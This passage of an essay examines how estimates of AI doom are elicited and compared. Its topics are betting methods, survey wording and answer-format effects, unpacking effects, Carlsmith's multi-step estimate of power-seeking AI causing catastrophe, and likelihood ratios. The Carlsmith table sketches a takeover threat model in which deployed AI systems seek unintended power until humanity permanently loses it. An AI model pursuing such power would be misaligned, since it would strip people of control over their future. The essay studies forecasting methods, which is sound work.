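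The problem remains even if some people survive. Suppose the event is a takeover, after which a prize would be worth, say, a quarter of its normal value, u. Farah's credence in takeover is 80 percent, so a ticket that pays if there is no takeover is worth 0.2u to her. A certain prize would be worth 0.2u + 0.8 × 0.25u, or 0.4u, so an urn ticket with probability q of winning is worth 0.4qu. She is indifferent between the two tickets at q = 0.5, and the method therefore gives her credence in takeover as 50 percent. It would give the same result for someone who thinks the chance is 50 percent and expects to enjoy prizes just as much under AI rule.

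Decision theorists call utility state-dependent when the value of a prize depends on which state of the world the winner ends up in. In 1990, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed how much this weakens Savage's result. A person's choices depend on the probability of each state multiplied by the value of prizes in that state, so an observer can assume a higher probability and a correspondingly lower value and predict exactly the same choices. Savage got a single set of probabilities only by adopting the convention that a prize is equally good in every state, which is mostly harmless for rain but plainly false for extinction.

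### Caplan's bets on the end of the world

Bettors can avoid part of the problem if one side pays in advance. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who finds the fear of AI doom fanciful, paid Yudkowsky $100. Under the terms that Caplan (2017) published, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth, even if AI has taken over.

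Yudkowsky has the use of the $100 in either case and repays only if the world is still there. Let p be his probability that he will never have to pay, and D the value to him in 2017 of a dollar due in 2030. If he cares only about the money, he gains by accepting when

100 > (1 − p) × 200 × D.

Someone who values future money as highly as present money has D = 1, and gains from the bet only if p is above 50 percent. But at a real discount rate of 5 percent a year, D is 1 ÷ 1.05¹³, or about 0.53. The $200 is then worth $106 in 2017, and accepting the bet implies a p of about 6 percent or more. At 5.5 percent, $100 doubles in thirteen years, so the bet requires almost no belief in doom. Caplan described it as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent.

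Caplan made a second bet nine years later. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that he paid Greg Colbourn $250 in exchange for $500, again adjusted for inflation and due on the same day in 2030. This bet lasts less than four years, so the discount rate matters much less than in the first. The table gives the lowest probability of doom at which each bet pays for the pessimist, treating the second as lasting four full years.

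| Real discount rate | 2017 bet (13 years) | 2026 bet (4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 3% | 27% | 44% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 5.5% | about 0% | 38% |

These figures are minimums. At a rate of 5 percent, people with credences of 10 percent and 99 percent would both accept the 2017 bet, so accepting it wouldn't show which credence a person held.

Even the minimums hold only if the bettor had no cheaper way to get money early. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Suppose Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 from a bank at a real rate of 3 percent. In 2030 he would owe about $147 instead of $200, and if the world had ended he would owe nothing. The bank loan is better for him if humanity survives and just as good if it doesn't, so if he only wanted money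 he should turn Caplan down whatever his p. Colbourn's terms amount to a loan at about 19 percent above inflation. If he couldn't borrow for less, his acceptance is a stronger sign of belief than Yudkowsky's, but if he could, he must have had some other reason to accept.

Yudkowsky had a reason for betting with Caplan besides his own estimate of doom. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency, while Caplan had won every bet he had made. Yudkowsky explained under the announcement of their bet that he wanted to exploit this record by having Caplan bet on the world's survival, and that his offer did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". This was largely a joke, but anyone who really believed that Caplan always wins would think doom less likely once he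 had bet against it, so the bet would interfere with the belief it was meant to measure.

We can learn just as little from the bet about which causes Caplan fears. Limiting it to AI gains him nothing, because he couldn't collect his winnings if the world ended for some other reason. He would therefore gladly have given the same odds on the world ending from any cause.

Caplan also thinks pessimists would obviously borrow massively to enjoy their last years if they took their view seriously, and he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. But this follows only for extreme estimates with near deadlines. Suppose someone has $100 to spend now and $100 to spend after 2030, can borrow without interest, and gets satisfaction that rises with the logarithm of spending. If they put a 50 percent chance on the world ending before 2030, they should spend $133 now and keep $67 in case they survive.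 At 90 percent, they should spend $182 and keep $18. Most p(doom) figures have later deadlines than 2030 or none at all, and a person who says 80 percent for the century may think the next few years are fairly safe. People who fear for everyone else may also prefer to spend the money on prevention.

### How people use the percentage scale

People give nearly all p(doom) estimates without betting on them, so the estimates also depend on how people turn a feeling of confidence into a number. *Apparent age and gender differences in survival optimism* (Comerford, 2021) examines this with surveys that ask older people for the percentage chance that they will live to a certain age. Comerford treats each answer as the sum of a belief, a random error and a reporting bias, and the bias can be larger at some points on the scale than at others. A difference of five percentage points may therefore reflect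 a big difference in belief at one part of the scale and a small one at another.

Some answers hardly express a probability. In early waves of the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey, 43 percent of respondents answered survival questions with exactly 0, 50 or 100. Among those who gave themselves a 50 percent chance of living to 75, 63 percent said immediately afterwards that they did not think living to 75 and dying sooner were equally likely. Many had apparently used 50 to mean "I have no idea". Such contradictions were even more common in answers about the stock market.

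Comerford found similar behaviour in an English survey that followed the same people over several years. He looked at 4,795 respondents who had grown old enough to be asked about a higher target age, such as 85 instead of 80. About one in twenty gave the same percentage in three successive interviews, although the target had become harder to reach and they reported no improvement in health. About half of these people repeated an answer of 50%.

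How often people answer 0 or 100 percent varies by country. In a 2006 survey, 37,512 people over fifty in fourteen European countries and Israel were asked for their chance of living another 11 to 15 years. In Ireland 24.8 percent of respondents said 100 percent, compared with 4.8 percent in the Czech Republic. In Denmark 24 percent did, compared with 8.2 percent in Belgium, although life expectancy was about a year lower in Denmark. The share who answered zero ranged from 1.6 percent in Greece to 9.8 percent in Poland.

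Comerford attributes this to a difference in how people report, not in how optimistic they are. If the cause were optimism, he argues, choosing 0 and choosing 100 should have a strong negative correlation, but he finds only weak correlations, between −0.04 and −0.13. This argument seems mistaken, because each person gives only one answer and few choose either extreme. When 14.1 percent choose 100 and 5 percent choose 0, as in the whole sample, the correlation between the two choices has to be about −0.09, whatever people's reasons for choosing them. The contrast between Denmark and Belgium is better evidence for a difference in reporting.

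Uneven reporting can make groups appear to differ in their beliefs when they don't. Earlier researchers had concluded that women are more pessimistic than men about how long they will live. In the English survey, women's answers did fall further below the official life tables than men's, by almost four percentage points. But women live longer, so they are more likely than men to reach an age such as 80, and both sexes understate high probabilities more than low ones. After Comerford allowed for the true probability of reaching the age in question, the gap shrank to 0.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. He also compared women of 69 asked about reaching 80 with men of 61 asked about reaching 75, since both had a 79.5 percent chance according to the life tables. Their answers did not differ reliably.

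Older people seemed more optimistic, by 1.2 points for each extra year of age. This difference disappeared in much the same way when Comerford accounted for the jumps in the target age.

The distortion may not lie entirely in the reporting. People may really believe that their chances are closer to even than the life tables indicate, and the regression can't distinguish this from a reluctance to say 90. The respondents who contradicted their own answer of 50 percent are stronger evidence that the number can differ from the belief. Comerford's adjustments did help predict who would die, raising a standard measure of fit from under 3 percent to over 6, so the raw answers held more information than they seem to when taken literally.

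Estimates of p(doom) can't be corrected against observed rates, as people's estimates of their own survival can be corrected against a life table. Two equally worried people might say 70% and 90% because one avoids the ends of the scale and the other favors them. The wording of the question also affects their answers. A long record of forecasts on settled questions would help a listener compare their numbers, but few people who give a p(doom) have one.

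### The urn without a prize

The urn can still serve as a common standard if we drop the prize and ask whether an AI takeover by 2100 is more likely than drawing a red ball from an urn with 70 red balls in 100. Without a prize, it doesn't matter what money would be worth after a takeover. George can also use this kind of question to check a percentage he gives out of habit. He may say "70 percent" and then realise that he would be more surprised to draw a white ball from an urn with 60 red balls in 100 than to see a future without takeover. If so, his credence in takeover is below 60 percent.

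We can use ordinary prizes to test whether an urn with 70 red balls inspires the same confidence in Farah as in George, because drawing a ball doesn't change what money is worth. So we don't have to assume they share that confidence, as Elliott's parody might suggest. If both value a ticket that pays out on red at 70 percent of the way from nothing to the prize, they have the same credence in red by the betting account's own standard. They then only have to judge whether takeover is more or less likely than that draw. This method combines preferences with direct comparisons of confidence. Elliott shows formally in *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* that the two together determine a single set of probabilities if they meet certain conditions.

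The comparison can again involve a choice if survival is at stake instead of a prize. Imagine that humanity faces extinction from AI with probability p, and also an asteroid that will kill everyone if somebody draws a red ball from an urn, which has probability q. You can remove one of the two dangers. If you remove the AI danger, humanity survives with probability 1 − q, and if you remove the asteroid, with probability 1 − p. Someone who cares only about survival, and minds both ways of dying equally, will remove the AI danger exactly when p is greater than q. Their choice therefore shows whether they think extinction from AI is more likely than drawing a red ball. But the choice is imaginary, and people can be wrong about what they would do.

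A person may also have no exact number of red balls at which drawing one seems as likely as takeover. George might be sure that takeover is more likely than drawing a red ball when 55 of the balls are red, and less likely when 85 are, but have no opinion about the numbers in between. His "70 percent" is then the middle of that range. Somebody else with the same range could just as honestly say 60 or 80.

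## How the question and the method of answering change the number

If George's credence is only a range, something other than his beliefs has to determine which number in it he gives, and often that is how he is asked. Researchers can measure this effect by randomly dividing people into groups and asking each group differently. The groups should have roughly the same knowledge and beliefs, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the question or the answer format caused the difference.

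### Three wordings for AI researchers

The most widely quoted survey numbers on AI risk come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run since 2016 among people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) describes the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Nearly all of them answered one of three questions about extreme risk, chosen at random. Each question asked what probability they put on "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the questions differed only in the cause and the deadline.

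| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | none | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances" | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so a person with consistent beliefs can't give the event in the second row a higher probability than the event in the first. In a group of such people, the median for the second event can't be higher either. Here it was twice as high. Nobody contradicted themselves, because each person answered only one of the questions, but two random halves of a group with consistent beliefs would produce this pattern only by luck.

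Chance is unlikely to explain the 3.2-point difference between the two means. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives the standard deviation of answers to the first question as 23 points. If answers to the second varied as much, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points, so the difference is almost three times its standard error. The 2022 round also produced medians of 5 and 10 percent for these two wordings.

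The second wording probably gets higher answers because it suggests how extinction could happen. Someone who reads only "future AI advances" has to think of a route to extinction, and may not think of a convincing one. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the same effect in 1982, when they asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's typical answer was more than three times as high, even though its event was narrower.

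The doubled median makes the effect look bigger than it is. People tend to answer with round numbers such as 1, 5, 10 and 20, so a median tends to jump from one of these to the next when a few answers change. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes a more informative comparison from the paper. Depending on the wording, between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave a probability of 10 percent or more, a difference of about one respondent in ten. (The paper says "greater than 10 percent", which can't be right if no wording had a median above 10.)

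A fourth question in the same survey produced lower estimates. It asked respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, and to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Only 38 percent of respondents gave "extremely bad" 10 percent or more. The answers should have been higher than those in the table, because "extremely bad" is broader than extinction or permanent disempowerment and the question takes the arrival of such machines for granted, but respondents also had to give shares to four other outcomes.

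Reports of the survey left most of this out. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 all gave some version of a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. They could also have used the 10 percent in the second row, or the means of 16 or 19 percent. IFLScience wrongly called the 5 percent a mean. The actual means for the wordings that produced it were about three times as high.

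### The round of December 2024

AI Impacts asked researchers the questions again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people invited by mistake. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at such venues.

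The median answer to the first question in the table was now 10 percent, double the figure for 2023. The mean rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. Across all three wordings, 51 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or more. If two in every hundred had said 5 instead of 10, the median would have been below 10 again. The doubling is therefore poor evidence that researchers became twice as worried in those fourteen months, though they may well have become more worried.

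People's answers differ from one another far more than they change with the wording. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, points out that a quarter of the respondents in the new round gave 1 percent or less and another quarter gave 25 percent or more. By Kauk's count, the middle 90 percent of answers to the first question in 2023 ranged from 0 to 70 percent. A change of wording that moves the mean by 3 points can't explain that spread, so much of the disagreement must have another source.

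Part of the spread could still be noise in each person's answer. Nobody can ask a person the same question twice as though for the first time, but Kauk could do this with large language models. He put the first question to 241 of them, five times at each setting. Nothing a model had learned changed between runs, but its answer often did. Such changes made up almost half of the variance among single answers. A language model's output isn't a belief, and people may be steadier. (The models' median was 10 percent. Kauk thinks they probably echo published surveys, so it doesn't independently confirm the researchers' figure.)

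The widest gap between two wordings in these surveys concerns dates. In 2023 the researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every *task* by 2047, and an even chance that every *occupation* would be fully automatable by 2116, 69 years later. In the new round the dates were 2042 and 2098. Since an occupation seems to consist of tasks, the first event should bring about the second, or nearly so. Grace and colleagues found the gap surprising and could not fully explain it. They note that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that the question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs. The gap matters for p(doom) because many estimates have a deadline of 2100. A researcher who has just answered 2042 has almost sixty years before that deadline in which to imagine things going wrong,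 compared with two years for a researcher who has just answered 2098.

### Five percent or one in fifteen million

When people estimate very small probabilities, the answer format can matter more than the wording of the question. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published an experiment in which members of the public estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median answer of 5 percent. Another version asked for a chance of "1 in X" and listed the probabilities of some rare events for comparison, such as being struck by lightning. The median answer to that version was 1 in 15 million. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) calculates in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that the two medians differ by a factor of 750,000.

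The two versions differed in both format and reference events, so the comparison can't show which difference had the larger effect. Both plausibly had some. On a percentage scale, the natural answers for something unlikely are 1, 2 or 5, and a person who wanted to say 1 in 15 million would have to write 0.0000067 percent. In the "1 in X" format, they would only have to add a few zeros to X. The reference events also give people a sense of what size of number is reasonable. Someone who learns that the odds of a lightning strike are one in many thousands, and feels that extinction is much less likely, will give a very large X.

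Neither median seems to be the public's real credence. A person at 5 percent should find extinction as likely as drawing the one red ball from an urn of 20, and a person at 1 in 15 million should find it almost as unlikely as winning a big lottery with one ticket. Most people have probably never thought about extinction in a way that would favour either comparison. They feel that it is unlikely, and the question's format turns that feeling into a number.

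A LEAP report author replied to Bouchard that this is a problem with measuring low probabilities, distinct from the effect of phrasing in general. That seems fair, because the two answers differ by only 5 percentage points, despite the enormous ratio between them, and a change of format is unlikely to turn anyone's 80 percent into 1 in 15 million. The experiment casts the most doubt on comparisons between low estimates. If one person says 0.1 percent and another says 3 percent, the second may just have been thinking in whole percentages.

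### Fifty percent as "no idea"

People may also say 50 percent when they mean that they have no idea, as in the survival surveys. In "Fifty-Fifty = 50%?" (1999), Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin concluded that the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty" influences these answers. People gave such answers less often when they marked a printed scale from 0 to 100 percent than when they had to come up with a figure themselves.

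AI Impacts lets its respondents write any number, so the same thing could happen there. Suppose nine-tenths of a group give answers that average 5 percent, and the remaining tenth write 50 because they have no idea. The mean is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50, or 9.5 percent, almost double the average among people with an opinion, while the median hardly moves. This may explain some of the gap between the survey's medians and its much higher means, although people who are truly alarmed also raise the mean.

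Even for someone who knows nothing, whether 50 percent is the right number depends on how they divide up the possibilities. If George considers only doom and its absence, and gives them equal shares, each gets 50 percent. Without learning anything new, he could instead consider extinction, survival under AI control and survival under human control, and give each a third. If "doom" covers the first two, its probability is now 67 percent.

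When a survey offers ranges to choose from, it divides up the possibilities for the respondent. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk Soares gave at Harvard. They used the AI Impacts question, but told people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded and gave them seven ranges to choose from. The lowest was "under 5%", and the middle one was 40 to 60 percent, labelled "roughly a coin flip". Among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the talk, the median answer beforehand was the middle range, whose midpoint is ten times the researchers' 5 percent.

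Most of that difference probably comes from the added assumption, which pushes estimates up, and from the fact that these people had chosen to attend an evening about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But the ranges must have had some influence too, since the middle of a list is an easy choice for anyone who is unsure. They also hide differences among sceptics. Someone at 4 percent and someone at 0.01 percent would both have ticked "under 5%", and Kestin and Soares counted both as 2.5 percent.

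The ranges also exaggerate how much the evening changed people's minds. Each range counts as its midpoint, so the median rose from 50 to 70 percent when the middle response moved up one range. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of the audience chose the same range both times.

When someone says 50 percent, a listener can check what it means by asking about a different event, such as takeover by a later date. Someone who gives the same 50 percent for takeover by 2040, by 2100 and at any time ever either thinks all the danger falls before 2040 or has no estimate. Their explanation should make it fairly clear which.

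### Shares of a panel in place of probabilities

In the LEAP question about the panel's vote at the end of 2030, experts predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario as "best matching" AI progress. The average answer was 23 percent for rapid progress and 28 percent for slow. When the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23 percent *chance* of rapid progress.

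To predict the share of panelists who will choose "rapid", a forecaster has to combine estimates of how likely rapid progress is, how many panelists would recognise it if it came, and how many would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. Two forecasters who differ greatly on how likely rapid progress is can therefore predict the same share.

| | Hana | Ivan |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rapid progress | 20% | 50% |
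| Share of the panel choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | 90% | 40% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | 10% | 12% |
| Expected share | 26% | 26% |

Hana's expected share is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10, and Ivan's is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 12, so both answer 26%. Ivan thinks rapid progress is two and a half times as likely as Hana does, but he expects the panelists to disagree about what they are seeing. A reader who mistook their answers for probabilities would wrongly conclude that they think rapid progress is equally likely.

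Hana might also have answered 10 percent, if she reported the share she thinks most likely. Her expected share of 26 percent is an average of two futures, and in neither of them do 26 percent of panelists choose "rapid". Bouchard gives the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull, a volcano in Iceland, has erupted again. The true answer will be close to either 0 or 100. According to Bouchard, a person who thinks an eruption is 51 percent likely should therefore say 100, and a person who thinks it is 49 percent likely should say 0.

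The example is less damaging than it looks, because if people report the average instead of the most likely share, the first person says 51 and the second 49, which are their probabilities. The institute's reading works for a volcano, since volcanologists will all agree on whether it erupted, but it fails for AI progress because panelists may disagree about what happened. Some of them already disagree about the present. Bouchard finds the slow scenario, in which robots load dishwashers and AI can handle half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs, very ambitious. The report's author replied that some respondents thought it had already come true.

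He also explained that the institute asked for a forecast of the panel's own verdict so that it could score the answers and reward accuracy. It could never score a direct forecast, because no measurement will settle which scenario best matches the world of 2030. He thought it legitimate to present the results as probabilities, provided that the report said "best matching". But after further criticism the institute changed the report, which by December 2, 2025, said that the average expert thinks 23 percent of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, in the same way.

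The corrected sentence is true, but readers still can't learn from it what the experts thought about AI. At least one participating superforecaster has said he misread the question and gave his own probability. If others did too, the average of 23 percent mixes answers to two questions. The institute could have asked for both the probability, for its readers, and the predicted share, for its scoring.

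Bouchard also objected that the panel had no option for little or no progress, so the list might make fast progress seem normal. The author answered that anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described could still choose it as the best match. This would let such people answer, but it doesn't tell us whether the list influenced everyone else. To find out, the institute would have to give part of the panel a different list. The author said the institute was running tests of this kind.

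### Adding up the routes to doom

People's estimates also tend to rise when they break an event into parts. In a 1994 study by Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler, students put the probability that a random death was from natural causes at 58 percent on average. Other students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes, and these added up to 73 percent. Psychologists call this an unpacking effect. A list reminds people of possibilities they didn't think of when given only the general description.

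Unpacking would presumably raise many people's p(doom) too. Someone who says 10 percent when asked about doom in general might give 8 percent to a takeover, 4 to an engineered pandemic, 3 to a war that AI sets off and 5 to permanent dictatorship, which add up to 20 if the outcomes don't overlap. The higher total isn't necessarily a bias, since in the study the higher estimates were more accurate. More than nine in ten deaths were from natural causes, so even the students who were given the list guessed too low.

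The total becomes unreliable when the list gets long, because people are reluctant to give any item a tiny probability. Suppose an alarmed person thinks of ten independent routes to doom and gives each 5 percent. The chance of escaping all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the probability of doom is about 40 percent. If the right figure for each route was 1 percent, the total should have been a little under 10 percent. The difference between 1 and 5 percent is easy to miss in a single estimate, but here it quadruples the total.

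A short list causes the opposite error. Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start, and asked how often each was the cause. With the full diagram, people gave "all other problems" about 8 percent. When the researchers removed several branches, that share should have risen to about 47 percent to cover the missing causes, but it rose only to 14 percent. A person who has worked out the chance of one kind of AI takeover in detail may similarly forget to allow for the kinds nobody has described.

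### Multiplying the steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is the best-known attempt to build an estimate from steps. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith released the report in April 2021 while working at Open Philanthropy. He considered one route to catastrophe by 2070, in which AI systems that can plan and understand their situation seek power nobody meant them to have. He estimated the probability of each step assuming that all the earlier steps had happened.

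| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek unintended power are much harder to build than attractive ones that might | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, with very costly results | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
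| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate was now more than 10 percent. Small shifts in the same direction compound, so they can double a product like this. A person could easily say 40 percent for one of these steps in the morning and 50 percent in the afternoon. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps and leaving the last alone gives 12 percent, while subtracting ten from each of those five gives 1.8 percent.

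Yudkowsky has argued that estimates of this kind are too low as well as unstable, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. With a 50 percent chance at each stage, Trump's overall chance was about 2 percent, but he won the nomination. One result doesn't prove that 2 percent was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen, but there are two good reasons to doubt the method.

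When people estimate the probability of a later step, they find it hard to imagine properly that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that controlling AI is a hard problem. Each of three steps towards disaster has a 90 percent probability if the problem is hard and a 10 percent probability if it is easy. Taken alone, each step is 50 percent likely, and multiplying these figures gives 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. But if the first step happens, the problem is probably hard, so the second becomes 82 percent likely, and the third, given both, 89 percent. The correct product is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36 percent. Carlsmith rightly asked himself for the conditional probabilities, but it is unclear whether anybody can estimate them without slipping back towards the unconditional ones.

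The other reason is that people avoid numbers close to 100 percent. Someone who is 95 percent sure of each of six steps should get 74 percent, but if they cautiously say 80 each time, they get 26. Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, went through the same six steps and arrived at 77 percent or more, which takes an average of about 96 percent per step. Carlsmith's average was about 61. A pessimist can therefore still reach a high estimate this way, but only by giving a probability close to 100 percent at every step.

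Carlsmith's product also covers only one route to catastrophe. A person who wants a p(doom) has to add the others, including catastrophes after 2070 and ones that involve no power-seeking AI. Still, multiplying can help counter people's tendency to believe detailed stories too readily, as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters did with Poland. Putting a number on every step makes it harder to overlook how many things must happen for the story to come true.

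Multiplying probabilities can lower or raise p(doom), depending on which outcome a person breaks into steps. In a 2022 post, "AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)", Soares argued that survival needs many things to go right, while a failure at any one of them could be enough for ruin. Suppose someone never goes above 70 percent for any step. If they list six things that must all happen for doom, they get at most 0.7⁶, or 12 percent, for doom. If they list six things that must all happen for survival, they get at most 12 percent for survival and therefore at least 88 percent for doom. These answers contradict each other, so the person would have to revise the steps in both lists until they agree. Most people who publish a p(doom) have made at most one of these lists.

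## How large the difference between 60 and 80 percent is

Suppose Julia and Karim are estimating the same event, an AI takeover by 2100, and they use the percentage scale in the same way and answer the same question. Julia says 60 percent and Karim says 80. Unlike Anna and Ben, whose estimates of 80 and 60 percent came from the same beliefs, Julia and Karim really disagree. How much they disagree depends on whether we measure it by how much evidence would close the gap, how well we could later tell who was right, or whether they would act differently.

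### The evidence between them

New evidence multiplies a person's odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Julia's odds of takeover are 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and Karim's are 4. To reach his estimate, she would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.7.

The difference between 60 and 80 percent isn't large. Julia thinks 60 out of 100 equally likely futures contain a takeover. If a warning sign would appear in 80 percent of those futures and 30 percent of the others, seeing it would leave 48 futures with a takeover and 12 without, and 48 out of 60 is 80 percent. So a single sign, even one that would appear in 30 percent of the futures without a takeover, is enough to raise Julia's estimate to Karim's.

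The same sign would raise a sceptic's estimate only from 1 percent to about 2.6 percent. Out of 10,000 futures, the sceptic would start with 100 takeovers and 9,900 safe futures, and be left with 80 takeovers and 2,970 safe futures. Moving from 1 to 2.6 percent therefore takes as much evidence as moving from 60 to 80 percent.

| Change in credence | Percentage points | Change in odds | Likelihood ratio needed |
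|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2.6% | 1.6 | 0.010 to 0.027 | 2.7 |
| 40% to 60% | 20 | 0.67 to 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 60% to 80% | 20 | 1.5 to 4 | 2.7 |
| 75% to 95% | 20 | 3 to 19 | 6.3 |
| 79% to 99% | 20 | 3.8 to 99 | 26 |
| 95% to 99% | 4 | 19 to 99 | 5.2 |

Equal steps in percentage points require different amounts of evidence, because the amount depends on the proportions by which the probabilities of doom and of avoiding it change. Going from 60 to 80 percent halves the probability of avoiding doom, from 40 percent to 20. Going from 79 to 99 percent is also a 20-point step, but it cuts that probability from 21 percent to 1, so the evidence has to rule out nearly every remaining way for things to go well.

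To get a feel for these ratios, suppose a coin is either fair or has two heads. Each time it lands heads, the odds that it has two heads double. Someone who starts out 60 percent sure that it has two heads should be 75 percent sure after one such toss and 86 percent sure after two, so Julia and Karim are between one and two tosses apart. The sceptics and the concerned forecasters in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, at 0.12 and 20 percent, were nearly eight tosses apart, although both gaps are about 20 percentage points.

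Karim and Julia may have read all the same papers and started from different assumptions, so the ratio doesn't imply that Karim has seen evidence that Julia has missed.

### What one outcome could settle

Suppose somebody in 2100 wants to judge whether Karim or Julia made the better estimate. If AI has taken over, the outcome favours Karim by 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or 1.33 to 1, because he gave it 80 percent and Julia gave it 60. If AI has not taken over, the outcome favours Julia by 2 to 1, because she gave it 40 percent and Karim gave it 20. A judge who started with no preference would put 57 percent on Karim's estimate in the first case and 67 percent on Julia's in the second.

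A long run of similar events would do better. Imagine many independent events of the same kind, with Julia giving 60 percent to each and Karim 80. Every event that happens multiplies the ratio in Karim's favour by 1.33, and every one that doesn't divides it by 2. It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply. If 80 percent is the right figure, the logarithm of the ratio in Karim's favour grows on average by

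0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.092

per event. If 60 percent is right, the logarithm of the ratio in Julia's favour grows by

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105.

Evidence that favours one figure over the other by 20 to 1 would make an undecided judge about 95 percent sure. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the expected evidence reaches that strength after 33 events if Karim is right and 29 if Julia is. Even if Karim's 80 percent is right, the record after 33 events would favour Julia by chance about 11 percent of the time.

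With doom, there is only one event to judge the estimates by, instead of thirty. If the takeover kills everyone, nobody will be left to compare them. People could compare them only if humanity survived, and survival would favor Julia's estimate by 2 to 1, even if 80 percent had been the right figure and humanity had been lucky.

### Sherman Kent's ranges

These calculations assume that Julia and Karim can tell a 60 percent belief from an 80 percent one. Intelligence analysts have argued about how finely anyone can distinguish probabilities since the early Cold War, when the CIA's estimates relied on words. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls an official estimate of March 1951 that called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites "a serious possibility". Kent, who helped produce the estimate, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but the head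 of the State Department's policy planning staff had understood far lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

He and a colleague, Max Foster, then tried to tie words to numbers. They began with eleven grades of probability and soon gave them up, because the evidence was too inexact for such sharp distinctions and no phrase could have conveyed them anyway. They settled on five:

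| Expression | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |

On this chart, Karim's estimate makes takeover "probable", while Julia's is at the top of "chances about even". But this difference in wording depends on where the boundary falls. If both estimates were five points higher, at 65 and 85 percent, both would count as "probable". That word covers 63 to 87 percent, and moving from one end of that range to the other takes a likelihood ratio of about 3.9, more than separates Julia from Karim. Julia also shares her phrase with someone at 40 percent, who thinks takeover is less likely than not.

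Listeners may not understand the words as Kent defined them, either. In a companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

### Fine distinctions in geopolitical forecasts

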